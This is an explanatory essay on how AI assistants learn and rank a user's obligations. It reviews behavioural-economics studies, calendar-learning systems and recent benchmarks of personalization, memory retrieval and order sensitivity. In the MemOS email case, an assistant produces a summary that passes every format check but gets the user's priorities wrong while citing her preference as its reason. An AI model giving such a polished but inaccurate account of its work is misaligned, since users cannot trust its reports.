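If an assistant fitted the standard choice model to the chocolate figures, it would treat the participants' mistake as a preference. Without deadlines, 86.7% of people took the larger reward, so with b set to 1 the two extra chocolates are worth 1.87 units. With deadlines, the gap falls to 0.79 units. The fitted model would account for the drop by giving the 10-minute deadline a value of 1.09 units, or about 1.2 chocolates, even though the participants gained nothing from it.

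The effect changed some people's choices, but 69% still took the larger reward. It was stronger in people who described themselves as busy, who are also the people most likely to want an assistant. Ercolano (2018), in *People tend to choose impractical and ineffective approaches to tasks and deadlines*, reports that it weakened when the researchers reminded people of the payoffs at the moment of choice. He also describes a companion paper by Zhu and other co-authors, in which people took a distant deadline as a sign that a task was difficult. This can lead them to postpone the task or give up. Ruth may put off her tax form both because a coupon that expires tonight draws her attention away from it and because the form's ten-day deadline makes it look harder than it is.

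*Navigating the Balance Between Urgency and Importance* (Wu, 2024) gives a reason not to correct for this by having every assistant mark urgent tasks down. In its two experiments, people played a game in which they ordered tasks with different deadlines and point values, and earned real money for points. They made the opposite mistake, losing points by pursuing valuable tasks while others expired. In the baseline version of the second experiment, the orders people chose had a correlation of 0.41 with an order based purely on importance, and only 0.05 with one based purely on urgency. In the first experiment, people who planned the whole order in advance did nearly as well as possible.

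Wu suggests several reasons for the difference. Her tasks ranged from about 50 to 450 points, whereas three chocolates are worth nearly as much as five, and her instructions told players to maximize their points. With many tasks on the screen, no single deadline may have felt pressing. Her game also showed each task's importance next to it. Ruth's inbox shows deadlines but not importance, so I expect it to be closer to the chocolate study, but the same person could well make one mistake at her desk and the other when planning on a Sunday.

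### How an assistant copies the habit

Zhu's everyday example is email, which people constantly check and answer when they could be working on the revenue report. If an assistant learns from which messages Ruth opens and answers first, it will find that a deadline, or a phrase such as "by end of day", predicts her attention well. It will then rank such messages higher, including the ones she would have been happy to ignore.

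Prediction can also turn a tendency into a rule. When a client meeting clashed with an evening with her family, Ruth chose the meeting eight times out of ten. If the assistant knows nothing else about the clashes, its best guess is the meeting every time, which is right 80% of the time. Guessing the meeting at random in 80% of cases would match her choice only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). But a ranking that always puts the meeting first doesn't reflect the two evenings she kept for her family, which may be the two she cared about most. If she follows the ranking because it's convenient, her next ten choices will all be meetings, and the assistant will have more evidence that she prefers them, even though its ranking influenced those choices.

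An assistant could also work against the habit by sorting Ruth's messages before she sees them and showing her what each task is worth when she has to choose. A common remedy is the Eisenhower box, a grid that sorts tasks by urgency and importance. Zhu told Government Executive that it doesn't overcome the bias, because people have usually answered a message before they think of sorting it. The assistant's sorting only helps if it judges importance by something other than the order in which Ruth used to answer.

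### Calendars that learned before language models

Researchers were building assistants that learned from their users long before language models. In the early 1990s, Tom Mitchell and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed Calendar Apprentice, which derived rules from a person's past meetings and used them to suggest the length, place and time of new ones. In *Calendar Assistants that Learn Preferences*, Oh and Smith (2005) proposed an agent that would learn a user's "true preference" by observing the user schedule meetings, and use it to predict the best scheduling action. Their system first estimated simple preferences, such as preferred times of day, and then learned from pairs of options how the user judged more complicated trade-offs.

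PTIME, the system Berry and colleagues built, combined questions with observation. Users sorted scheduling criteria by importance on a few screens. PTIME converted the answers into numbers, offered several possible times for each meeting, and adjusted the numbers according to which option the user picked. Its observations were therefore limited to comparisons among the options it showed.

PTIME's formula improved on a weighted sum by including pairs of criteria. Suppose one meeting slot scores 0.9 for its time and 0.2 for who can attend, and another scores 0.55 for both. A weighted sum with equal weights gives both slots 0.55, even though a good time is of little use if the right people can't come. PTIME's formula can add a term for the lower of the two scores. With weights of 0.2 on time, 0.2 on attendance and 0.6 on the pair, the first slot scores 0.34 and the second 0.55. For seven criteria,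 the formula requires 28 weights, which is a lot to learn from one person's meetings.

Importance and urgency were the first two factors on the list from the interviews, but the model's seven criteria include neither. The criteria do include meeting times, lengths, locations and participants, which a calendar contains. PTIME could therefore learn that Ruth dislikes meetings on Friday afternoons, but not that her son's play matters more than either of two meetings she might hold on Thursday. Berry and colleagues also warned that asking people about their preferences can change or even create those preferences, so the opening questions may have created some of those that people reported.

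### Learning from 1,000 simulated people

An assistant that learns from behaviour has none to learn from on its first day, when its mistakes are most likely to make the user switch it off. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this problem with simulated users. Language models played 1,000 people, drawn from a pool that matched census data, going through a week of daily activities with an assistant that sometimes offered help. The researchers sorted the preferences these characters expressed into five categories: when to interrupt, which areas of life to put first, how much to do without asking, how to phrase things, and how to adapt to the setting.

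Training on the resulting conversations gave a model a general idea of how preferences vary. The model then adapts to one real person on that person's own device through activation steering, which adjusts the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer without changing the trained model itself. Simple feedback from the user determines the direction of the adjustment.

In simulation, steering did about as well as reinforcement learning from human feedback, a much more intensive form of training. In a study with 34 people, participants preferred the personalized assistant's responses more often than the alternatives, and their satisfaction, trust and comfort rose over several sessions. These results are encouraging about the assistant's manners and timing, but they don't show that it put anyone's obligations in the right order. People might rate a pleasant assistant just as highly if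 it ordered their obligations poorly.

The simulated people matter most when an individual's behaviour reveals little about their priorities. When two hypotheses about Ruth have a likelihood ratio of 1, her assistant's prior odds decide between them, and those odds come from characters that a language model wrote. If most simulated parents who pick meetings are ambitious and few are under pressure, the assistant will infer that Ruth is ambitious, and her eight meetings out of ten won't change that. Xuan and colleagues checked that their characters' activities matched real statistics on how people spend their time. This check is sensible, but it tests behaviour rather than priorities, and many parents spend their evenings on things they'd rank second.

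### Learning rules by watching one person

An assistant can instead watch one user closely. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) introduces Coco, a desktop assistant that learns when its user wants help. If Ruth ran Coco while writing her client report, it would work as follows.

1. Coco captures her screen along with her mouse and keyboard actions. It discards images that barely differ from the last one it kept.
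2. A model called the Observer Agent, which can run on her own computer, reads the images and writes a short entry. The entry describes what she has been doing, what she is probably trying to do, and the case for or against offering help, and it ends with a yes or a no.
3. Coco stores the entry in its memory. From time to time it condenses entries into general statements, which might include "Ruth builds her reports from last month's spreadsheet", and links each statement to the entries that support it. New entries can revise old statements. The Observer Agent receives its latest entries and the most relevant statements the next time it looks at her screen.
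4. If the decision was yes, a second model, the Execution Agent, searches the memory for anything else it needs and offers help.
5. Coco scores the offer 1 if Ruth engages with it and 0 if she rejects it. An assistant that learned only from these scores might simply go quiet, since nobody can reject an offer it doesn't make. Coco therefore also looks back at moments when it stayed silent, and counts a mistake if Ruth then repeated the same operation, got stuck or turned to an AI for help.
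6. For each mistake, the model writes the entry it should have written. Coco uses the corrected entries to retrain a small add-on to the model, or to revise a list of plain-language rules that it follows from then on.

When one of the researchers used Coco for a week, its rules about when to help became more specific. By the second day, it had learned to offer help when "TODO" appeared on the screen and to stay silent when technical output did. By the fifth, it helped only if the user was filling in the "TODO", and stayed silent while they scrolled through the document to check it. By the seventh, it distinguished between writing something new, where the user welcomed help, and inserting material they had already verified, which they preferred to do themselves.

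Ten people used Coco for a week on their everyday work. Shao and colleagues scored its offers of help using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if an assistant makes few unwanted offers and misses few moments when the user wants help. The average score rose from 0.199 to 0.515. Coco scored zero for six people on the first day because it made them no helpful suggestions, but it later made some for all six. The study had no comparison group using Coco without adaptation, so some of the rise could have come from people learning how to use it. The score also counts a missed opportunity only if the user asked for help directly, so it may understate the misses, as Shao and colleagues acknowledge.

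In a larger test, a language model simulated four users with different attitudes to help and decided, for 3,279 moments of computer use, whether each would want any. With the best of three small models, adaptation raised the average F1 score from 0.19 to 0.48, but the gains were uneven. The score rose from 0.14 to 0.81 for an eager user and from 0.18 to 0.21 for a reserved one, and it stayed at 0.39 for one who wanted to learn by doing. The assistant also offered help in 25% of the moments when none was needed, up from 5%. Much of what it learned was to offer help more often, which suits users who want a lot of help.

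Another version of the assistant in the test, which received a full written description of the character, averaged 0.39, less than the version that learned from feedback. A small model may simply be bad at working out what a description implies at a given moment, but if the result holds for real people, it is a reason to watch behaviour rather than rely on instructions alone.

Coco learns when to help, and doesn't rank obligations. The same method could easily learn a ranking, though, by treating each reminder as an offer and recording each dismissal as a zero. Ruth's tax form is due in ten days. If she dismisses the reminder on each of the first nine mornings, an assistant that learns this way will stop showing it, and she won't be reminded on the day the form is due. Shao and colleagues warn that continual adaptation may reinforce "undesirable behavioral patterns" or fit too closely to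 a passing phase, and they recommend letting users inspect, correct and reset what the assistant has learned.

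## How accurately assistants rank obligations in tests

Researchers need to know how a user would have ranked her tasks to count an assistant's mistakes, such as when it stops reminding her about a tax form. The companies that sell assistants don't publish these counts, so the available figures come from academic tests. Few of these tests base their answer keys on a real person's priorities.

### A simulated year of calendar clashes

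*PEARL* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduced CalConflictBench, the test whose task comes closest to ranking a person's obligations. It simulates a year in the calendars of ten invented people in two invented organizations. Each person faces 104 clashes between events. For each clash, the assistant must accept exactly one event, decline the rest, and rank all the events.

To build the test, Li and colleagues interviewed people in research and technology jobs and studied real calendars and organization charts. For each job, such as laboratory head, PhD student or software engineer, they wrote down the usual meetings and a weighted set of priority principles, such as meeting deadlines or looking after staff. They then generated clashes between events whose correct answers follow from the principles, and human annotators checked the results. The assistant receives the clashing events, the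 organization chart, and up to 20 earlier clashes with the person's choice in each, but not the principles. It gets feedback after every decision.

One of the invented people is James Carter, a PhD student in a biomedical laboratory. At about 2:30 one afternoon he has a planning meeting, an equipment calibration, a session to speed up a data-processing script, a reading group and a résumé workshop. In the answer key, the calibration counts as a correct choice because a badly calibrated instrument could spoil his experiments, and the workshop ranks last.

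The test scores each ranking by how high it places the correct event:

ranking score = 1 − position / (M − 1)

M is the number of clashing events, and the position counts from 0 at the top. If an assistant puts the planning meeting first and the calibration second, the position is 1 and the score is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, even though the assistant has accepted the wrong event. Last place scores 0, and random rankings average 0.5. The formula ignores the order of the other four events, so an assistant that puts the calibration first could score 1 even if the rest of its list is mostly wrong.

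With five events in each clash, the results over the full year were as follows.

| Model | Wrong choices | Average ranking score | Fall in errors from first quarter to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 80% | 0.50 | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 35% | 0.83 | 9% |
| Qwen3-30B-Think | 35% | 0.82 | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38% | 0.81 | 9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45% | 0.76 | −3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 0.62 | −3% |

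The better models did much better than chance, but a 35% error rate would still mean about 36 wrong choices a year for someone with 104 clashes. When GPT-5 chose wrongly, it ranked the correct event about third on average, assuming it ranked the correct event first whenever it accepted that event.

### Why a year of feedback barely helped

The last column of the table shows how much each model learned, which for most was very little. GPT-5's 9% improvement means it made roughly ten mistakes in a person's first 26 clashes and nine in the last 26. Across ten people, each quarter contains 260 decisions, so a difference that small could easily be chance. Li and colleagues also tried a prompt that made a model restate its past observations before deciding, and its errors rose by 16% over the year.

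The researchers conclude that the models are bad at inferring a person's principles and retaining them. Showing a model 20 past clashes between events instead of one did not consistently improve its results. Adding more events to a clash increased errors even on a person's first decision, so part of the difficulty is comparing the events themselves.

The test's design also limits learning. An ordinary model in CalConflictBench has no notes and has access to only the latest 20 clashes, so it has no more evidence at decision 104 than at decision 21. A human secretary with the same limits would probably stop improving too.

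Gemini 2.5 Flash made the wrong choice in 30% of people's first clashes, before it had seen any of their decisions, and in 38% over the whole year. There were few first clashes, so the difference may be due to chance. Still, the figures suggest that most of its correct answers came from the job descriptions and its own defaults rather than from anything it learned about the person.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published CalConflictBench results for newer ones.

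### An assistant trained to keep notes

PEARL, the assistant that Li and colleagues trained for this test, keeps notes in a Strategy Hub, which holds up to ten plain-language strategies of at most 350 characters each. A strategy for a laboratory head might be "calls with funders outrank internal meetings". The hub starts empty, and PEARL can read or rewrite it before each decision, so something it worked out in January can still affect a choice in December.

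Li and colleagues trained PEARL by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. In each round, PEARL earned rewards for giving a valid answer, accepting the correct event, ranking that event highly, and updating its store. In round t of N, the ranking reward had a weight of 0.5 × t/N and the store reward 0.5 × (1 − t/N). Training sequences had 20 rounds, so an update was worth 0.375 and a perfect ranking 0.125 in the fifth round, and the reverse in the fifteenth. This schedule is meant to encourage the model to gather evidence about a person early and apply it later. An update earns the same reward whether the note is right or wrong, so a bad note lowers the model's reward only when it leads to a bad choice.

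Qwen3-4B, the small model used as the starting point, made the wrong choice 45% of the time. Giving it the store without training reduced the error rate to 41%, while training it to imitate correct answers, without the store, reduced the rate to 27%. PEARL's error rate was 12%, about a third of GPT-5's. It also fell by 76% between the first and last quarters of the year, which would be from about 19% to 5% if the decline was steady.

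Some of this gain may come from learning about the jobs in general. Li and colleagues generated 40 people in four organizations, pooled their calendars, and split them at random into training and validation sets, so people with the same job, and therefore the same principles, could be in both. The model that imitated correct answers had no store and still eliminated 40% of the errors, so general lessons about these jobs evidently help a lot. PEARL's improvement during the year is better evidence that it learned from each person's choices.

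### The correct answer depends on the job

CalConflictBench assigns priorities by job, so any two PhD students in it have the same ones. An assistant that knew everything about PhD students but nothing about James Carter, a PhD student in the test, could get a perfect score. If James were planning to leave academia, the résumé workshop might be the most important hour of his week, but the test would mark an assistant wrong for ranking it first. The test also rules out compromises. The calibration ends at 2:40 and the workshop runs until 3:33, so a real person could go to both by arriving at the workshop ten minutes late.

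In one example from Li and colleagues, a doctor's appointment overlaps with a work meeting about a moderately serious technical incident. GPT-5 ranked the appointment first, while Qwen3-32B ranked the meeting first on the grounds that people can usually move a medical visit. Li and colleagues count Qwen3-32B's ranking as an error, because nobody can attend the appointment on the user's behalf and rebooking is often slow. Most people would probably agree, but someone with a routine check-up and sole responsibility for the broken system might not.

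Tests can reasonably use shared norms to judge urgency. In *RoleConflictBench* (2025), a test of how models handle conflicts between social roles, a majority of human annotators agreed with the urgency labels in 98% of cases. People agree much less about what to choose. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) gave 100 people 30 everyday tasks, such as choosing between a farmers' market and a cheaper chain. On the 22 tasks with distinct options, their agreement was 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. One of the exceptions was prioritizing an inbox, where nobody put the non-work emails first.

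Priorities at work may therefore be more conventional than most. If so, CalConflictBench probably overstates how well the same models would rank Ruth's obligations on a morning when she must choose between a school play and a client.

### Tests on real people's records

Recognizing that something needs doing seems to be much easier than ranking it. *Measure Before You Train* (2026) tested eleven systems on 231 real emails, in Italian and English, from a personal inbox. Of the 68 emails that needed a reply or a task, a simple statistical classifier ignored 18%, and the best generative language model ignored 4%, or about three emails. According to the study, developers rarely measure this error rate because the stored labels they could check against came from the system itself.

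Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Personal Intelligence Agents on Long-Horizon Real-User Daily Traces*, tested how much models can learn about a person from a record of daily life. Their test, JARVIS-Bench, uses logs of meals, work, travel, shopping, exercise and sleep that 42 people kept for 28 to 44 days. Each participant also answered 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences. Fifty-four models had to predict those answers, and guessing would get 25% right.

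| Model | No information about the person | Full daily record | Record plus a profile and a summary based on the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 35.0% | 55.0% | 73.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 35.4% | 54.0% | 70.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 34.7% | 49.1% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5 | 33.7% | 43.4% | 58.5% |

GPT-6 Astra had the best score of all 54 models in both of the last two columns. The summary in the last column is deliberately vague, but no real assistant would have it, so 73.2% is closer to an upper limit than to a prediction of real performance. The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra suggests that current models would probably do better on CalConflictBench too. However, newer models don't always score higher. With the full record, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 39.2% and the older Haiku 4.5 scored 46.6%.

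The scores in the middle column are less impressive than they look because about half the events in each record are invented. People log their days patchily, so Zhang and colleagues had a language model fill the gaps, guided by a summary of each participant's survey answers. The invented events were meant to express the same preferences that the test measures. When Zhang and colleagues removed them, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 49.1% to 38.1%, only 3.4 points above its score with no information. Qwen3.5-9B scored lower with the real entries than with no information. They didn't report this check for GPT-6 Astra. The 38.1% seems a fairer estimate of what Gemini 3 Pro could learn from a month of real, patchy logs, because the model that wrote the invented events had a summary of the participants' answers. Zhang and colleagues argue that the invented events make an existing signal denser.

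Questions about work and study were among the easiest. The hardest questions, like Ruth's choice between the report and the play, spanned several areas of life. Even with the summary, no model got more than 67.1% of these right.

Participants also marked moments when they would have wanted help from an assistant. Zhang and colleagues tested ten models, none newer than the GPT-5 and Qwen3.6 generations, on 254 moments from 15 people, who had wanted help at 111 of them. The best F1 score was 0.71. An assistant that always offered help would score 0.61, and several models did no better. The reason a model gave for offering help matched the participant's reason at most 40% of the time.

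JARVIS-Bench has a better answer key than CalConflictBench because each answer came from the person concerned. But the answers are stated preferences, and predicting them differs from ranking a list of obligations. No public test seems to combine real people, their real obligations and the order they would have chosen.

### Preferences that change or depend on the situation

People's principles stay fixed all year in CalConflictBench, but Ruth's might change after a new client or a bad school report. What she wants at 9 a.m. may also depend on how she slept.

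*KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on a simulated Android phone with 23 apps. The phone belongs to one of four characters: a researcher, a developer, a student or a grandmother. The assistant can read a log of the character's activity on the phone, but only GPT-4o, which plays the character, has the profile of their preferences. To order lunch the way the character likes it, the assistant has to work out their tastes from the log or ask.

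Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, completing 94% of the easier tasks with explicit instructions but only 44.2% of the 86 tasks that depended on the user's preferences. Its average score on those 86 tasks, which gives credit for partial success, was about 79%, so it often got most of an errand right. Chen and colleagues sorted its failures by cause, and their percentages imply that 32 of the 48 came from asking too little before acting, 13 from satisfying only some of the user's preferences, and just one from getting the preference itself wrong. It asked an average of 0.4 questions per task. Seed 2.0 Pro asked about twice as many and did worse, so asking more isn't enough if the assistant asks the wrong questions or misuses the answers.

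Another 64 tasks came with no instruction. When a character arrives at the office in the morning, for example, the assistant might order coffee, suggest it, or do nothing, and the correct choice depends on the character's routine. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 20 of these tasks. It intervened when it shouldn't have in 12 of them and failed to act when needed in four.

*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested changing preferences more directly. Its 56 constructed users have over 2,000 preferences in total, such as avoiding spicy food because of a stomach condition. Some preferences appear, change or lapse over a series of deliveries, shop visits and trips. The assistant has to notice these changes from scattered conversations and orders, many of which are irrelevant. Other preferences are conditional, and the assistant has to find a missing fact before it can apply them.

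Claude Opus 4.6 had the best average. It completed 50.3% of tasks when it could read the whole history and did worse when it relied on stored notes. Conditional preferences were the hardest. The Claude models averaged 46.0% overall but 27.4% on tasks where they had to notice that information was missing. Scores tended to fall later in a user's series, when there was more history to read.

Telling the models each user's true preferences helped only a little, raising the Claude average from 46.0% to 51.2% and the DeepSeek average from 44.1% to 52.7%. Most failures therefore had a cause other than misjudging what the user wanted. Chen and colleagues found that models often picked a popular or highly rated option regardless of the user's preference. Even if Ruth told her assistant that the play comes first, it might still rank her morning's tasks as it would for anyone else.

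The models were also inconsistent. Each attempted every task four times, and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at least once on 66.4% of tasks but all four times on only 33.7%. Its outcome therefore varied between attempts on about a third of the tasks, although the simulated user's replies may have varied too.

### The same list in a different order

Ruth's obligations reach the assistant in some order, perhaps with the newest email first. If the ranking reflects her preferences, that order shouldn't matter.

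The order in which items are listed affects how models rank them, at least for small models. In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) had three models rank films or books for a user, and shuffled each list 20 times. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. For lists of 25 items, the average was between 0.58 and 0.70. A list of 25 contains 300 pairs, so two rankings of the same list disagreed on the order of 45 to 63 pairs on average.

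Larger systems often leave quick choices to decision models, which pick one option from a list in a single step. In *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) tested ten of them on difficult exam questions with the options in different orders. When they counted only the questions a model answered correctly in every order they tried, its accuracy was 13.5% to 64.2% below its average accuracy. The loss grew with the number of options. When classifying customers' requests, OpenAI's Decisions API lost 2.2% with four options and 55.8% with 151.

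That jump comes partly from how Liu and colleagues measured accuracy. They tried as many orders as there were options, so with 151 options the model had to be right 151 times. A model that made a random error once in 180 answers would pass all four orders 98% of the time but all 151 only 43% of the time, which is close to what they found. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing just two orders of each list, and it still reports that answers changed more often as lists grew. The order mostly affected which of its few top-ranked options a model chose, especially when the model was uncertain.

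Other studies found smaller effects of option order. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that putting an option first made chat models only 2.1 percentage points more likely to choose it, although one of the effects for GPT-5 mini reached 23.3 points. *When Specifications Conflict* (2026) tested how models choose between conflicting descriptions of a task, and found that order made little difference unless a model had no clear preference between them.

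These results are consistent with each other if order mainly affects how assistants rank tasks with similar scores. With equal weights on urgency and importance, the play scores 0.75 and the client report 0.70, so Ruth's first task of the day could depend on which email arrived last. Her assistant couldn't correct for this by always marking down the first item, because the direction of the bias varies. The Llama model that Bito and colleagues tested favoured items near the end of the list, whereas *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that models shifted towards earlier items as lists grew longer.

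Wording can affect a model's judgments more than presentation details such as labels. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) examined models that judge pieces of writing. Changing the texts' labels or supposed authors moved scores by at most 1.57 percentage points. Endorsements and changes to the scoring instructions had much larger effects. One model, Clef, often chose the same text whether it was asked which of two was more helpful or which was less helpful. An assistant with this flaw could name the same task, such as filing a tax form, both when a user asks what to do first and when they ask what can wait.

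None of these studies used personal task lists, so the size of the effect on a morning brief is unknown, but developers can reduce it. Bito and colleagues tested a method in which the model picks the best item, removes it, shuffles the rest and picks again. This raised agreement between rankings to 0.76–0.83, but a list of 25 items needs 25 runs of the model. *One Pass, Any Order* (2026) describes a ranking model whose design makes it almost completely insensitive to order in a single run. Liu and colleagues achieved the same for decision models by having the model read each option with the question but without the other options. Adding this to a trained model lowered its accuracy by 1.1 points.

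Reading each option separately may work better for exam answers than for obligations, because how urgent one obligation is often depends on another. If Ruth's tax form needs a bank statement that takes nine days to arrive, an assistant has to read the two tasks together to see that requesting the statement is the urgent one.

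## How assistants misread what a user values

In VitaBench 2.0, telling models a user's true preferences raised their scores only a little, so a bad ranking doesn't always mean that the assistant lacked information. It may have retrieved the wrong memory, applied a true fact to an unrelated task, or used the model's default priorities instead of the user's. Any of these errors could put Ruth's client report above the school play. Collecting more data about her may make the assistant rely less on the defaults, but it also creates more chances to retrieve the wrong memory or apply a fact where it isn't relevant.

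### The wrong memory

*Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (Qin, Zhang et al., 2026) describes an assistant that sorted four emails for a fictional user, apparently an illustrator. One was an urgent note from her friend Dani about a shared studio. The others were about a client call that day, a loud networking event and a licensing newsletter. In earlier conversations, the user had mentioned that she disliked loud networking events, wanted long, quiet stretches for drawing, and now had Dani as a roommate. The assistant should therefore have ranked Dani's note high and the networking event low, and fitted the call around her drawing.

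For this request, the assistant received 20 records from MemOS, a program that stores and retrieves memories. The top three were near-copies of the request itself, and several others described the layout she liked for such summaries. The sixth recorded a "preference for automatic reassignment without reviewing relationship or workload context". The records included nothing about who Dani was or about the drawing time. The assistant recommended automatically reassigning Dani's note and the client call, the two matters that most needed her. It kept the networking event on her list as a yes-or-no decision, though she would gladly have skipped it.

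The summary passed every automatic check, including those for headings, senders, subject lines and the priority column, but it scored zero on all three personal points. The user could see at a glance that the layout was right, but she would have had to read the emails herself to find out that the priorities were wrong, and she had asked the assistant to do that reading for her. The summary also looked personal because it cited one of her preferences as its reason.

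Throughout the study, assistants handled form better than content. On tasks that produced a document or record, assistants using MemOS passed 84.8% of the checks on the result itself but averaged only 40.0% for using the right personal facts. They succeeded in 18.2% of these sessions.

Qin and colleagues tested assistants in 25 sessions with each of 20 invented users, in settings such as email, travel and shopping. The users mentioned facts about themselves and ways they liked things done, then later made requests that depended on this information without repeating it. Of the 360 tasks, 303 required both a personal fact and a preferred procedure. A task counted as a success only if the assistant scored at least 75% on each kind of memory the task required. Other sessions tested recall with direct questions. Every row below uses the same language model, Qwen3.7-Plus. Hermes, Claude Code and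 OpenClaw are agent programs with their own memory.

| What the assistant could draw on | Successful sessions |
|---|---|
| The exact memories each session required | 86.2% |
| PraxisMem, a memory manager that Qin and colleagues trained | 40.8% |
| As much of the recent history as fitted in the model's input | 27.4% |
| Hermes | 21.0% |
| Claude Code | 20.6% |
| MemOS | 14.5% |
| OpenClaw | 9.2% |

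The first row shows that the model could usually do the work once it had the right memories. With the first eight users, replacing Qwen3.7-Plus with the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised MemOS's success rate from 18.1% to 24.2%.

These assistants searched their memory at fixed points. When MemOS and similar systems had to decide whether to search, they did so in only 57.3% of sessions on average.

Applying a conflicting memory, as in the email case, seems to be one of the rarer failures. Qin and colleagues traced the causes of 275 failed tasks in another system, DualMem, which stores personal facts and procedures separately. In 136 of them (49%), the system hadn't retrieved a memory it needed. In 130 (47%), it had the relevant memories but not the connection between them. Ruth's assistant could similarly have a memory that she has a son and another that there is a play on Thursday, but not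 that he is in it. Competing memories caused only nine of the DualMem failures (3%).

Assistants often miss relevant memories, partly because of how they search. Many convert each stored fact and each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They retrieve the facts whose embeddings are most similar to the request's. This finds text about the same subject, which isn't necessarily the text that matters. "What should I do first this morning?" closely resembles Ruth's questions from other mornings, but hardly resembles "He was in tears when I missed the last one."

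*Thinking Ahead* (Chopra, Chintalapudi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether assistants can find relevant facts about a user that are worded very differently from the user's request. Each of its 535 requests, from 50 simulated users, depends on three to five such facts. For example, a user who asks about joining a sports league may once have mentioned that running hurt their knee. The paper also proposes a method in which a model imagines the steps that might follow from a request, then searches the memory for each step. This method found nearly three times as many of the necessary facts as the best alternative. Chopra and colleagues chose the requests to be hard for ordinary search, so the test doesn't show how common such requests are in daily use. Questions about priorities are probably often of this kind, because the reason an obligation matters may come from a conversation about something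 else.

### The overused fact

An assistant can also retrieve a true fact about the user and give it too much weight. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for something to help them sleep. Because the request and the stored preference are both about audio, the assistant retrieves the preference and recommends fast tracks.

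Feng and colleagues built a test, RPEval, that measures whether models can tell when a preference applies. They had GPT-4.1 write everyday requests, then invent preferences that an assistant should ignore, use as one consideration among others ("support"), or follow completely ("dominate"). This produced 8,255 pairs, and people checked the 953 in the final test set. The researchers explicitly instructed the models being tested to judge whether each preference was relevant. The table shows how often people and models chose correctly. The last column covers prompts with three to eight irrelevant preferences, where an answer counted as correct only if it ignored them all.

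| | Ignore | Support | Dominate | Ignore several at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% | 8% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% | 12% |

GPT-5 used an irrelevant preference 88% of the time, despite a warning in the prompt. Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring such preferences. The table gives this conclusion only mixed support, because the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored lowest with a single preference and highest with several. All four models date from 2025 or earlier. The correct answers also depend on judgement, and the annotators initially agreed on about 92% of them.

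Irrelevant facts about a user probably affect an assistant's answers because models tend to repeat and build on whatever is already in their input. When a user asked for a present for a cat, words from an unrelated preference, such as "reunion" and "lively", became more probable in the answer, and the suggestions shifted towards a party.

Feng and colleagues tested recommendations, but overuse could do more damage in a ranking, where one fact can change the score of every item. Suppose Ruth's cousin emails some holiday photos, which score 0.1 for urgency and 0.3 for importance. With a weight of 0.3 on urgency and 0.7 on importance, their priority is 0.24, well below everything else on her list. Ruth wrote that "family comes first" without photos in mind, but the assistant might apply it to anything from a relative and raise their importance to 1. The photos would then score 0.73 and rank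 second, behind the play at 0.81 but ahead of the tax form at 0.65 and the client report at 0.62.

Telling the model to be careful may not help. Feng and colleagues also tried their methods on real failures from a large commercial assistant. With an ordinary prompt, a model handled every preference correctly in 48% of these cases. With a reminder to consider relevance, it managed only 13%. Their own method, RP-Reasoner, reached 73%. It considers how a user who wanted a preference applied would have worded the request, using Bayes' rule:

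P(intention | request, memory) ∝ P(request | intention, memory) × P(intention | memory)

Suppose Ruth types "Sort my work emails". Given that she puts family first, the assistant might start with an 80% chance that she wants this preference applied. But someone who wanted that would limit the request to work emails perhaps 10% of the time, compared with 60% for someone who didn't. Multiplying each starting chance by the matching percentage gives 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so the chance that she wants the preference applied falls to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.12), or 40%. RP-Reasoner approximates this calculation by ranking the possible intentions on each factor and adding the ranks, because a language model can't reliably supply the probabilities.

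### The model default

An assistant with no stored memories can't retrieve the wrong fact or overuse a true one, but it still has to decide which task comes first. Researchers first studied the values behind such choices by examining models' opinions. In 2023, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* compared models' answers to poll questions with those of the American public. DailyDilemmas, a collection published in 2024, covered everyday choices. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) used test questions from both lines of work and found that a model's value preferences differed between short and long answers. A one-line reminder and a full morning brief could therefore reflect different priorities, even if the same model wrote both.

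More recent studies use dilemmas that people have posted online. *Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) took 5,728 dilemmas, such as whether to move to a city or stay in a small town, from four advice forums on Reddit. GPT-4o named the main value behind each option, and the researchers sorted these values into four groups. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash then chose an option in each dilemma. For each group of values, the study averaged how often a model chose it over each of the other three. Care and connection with others had the lowest average in all three models, and exploration and personal growth consistently scored higher.

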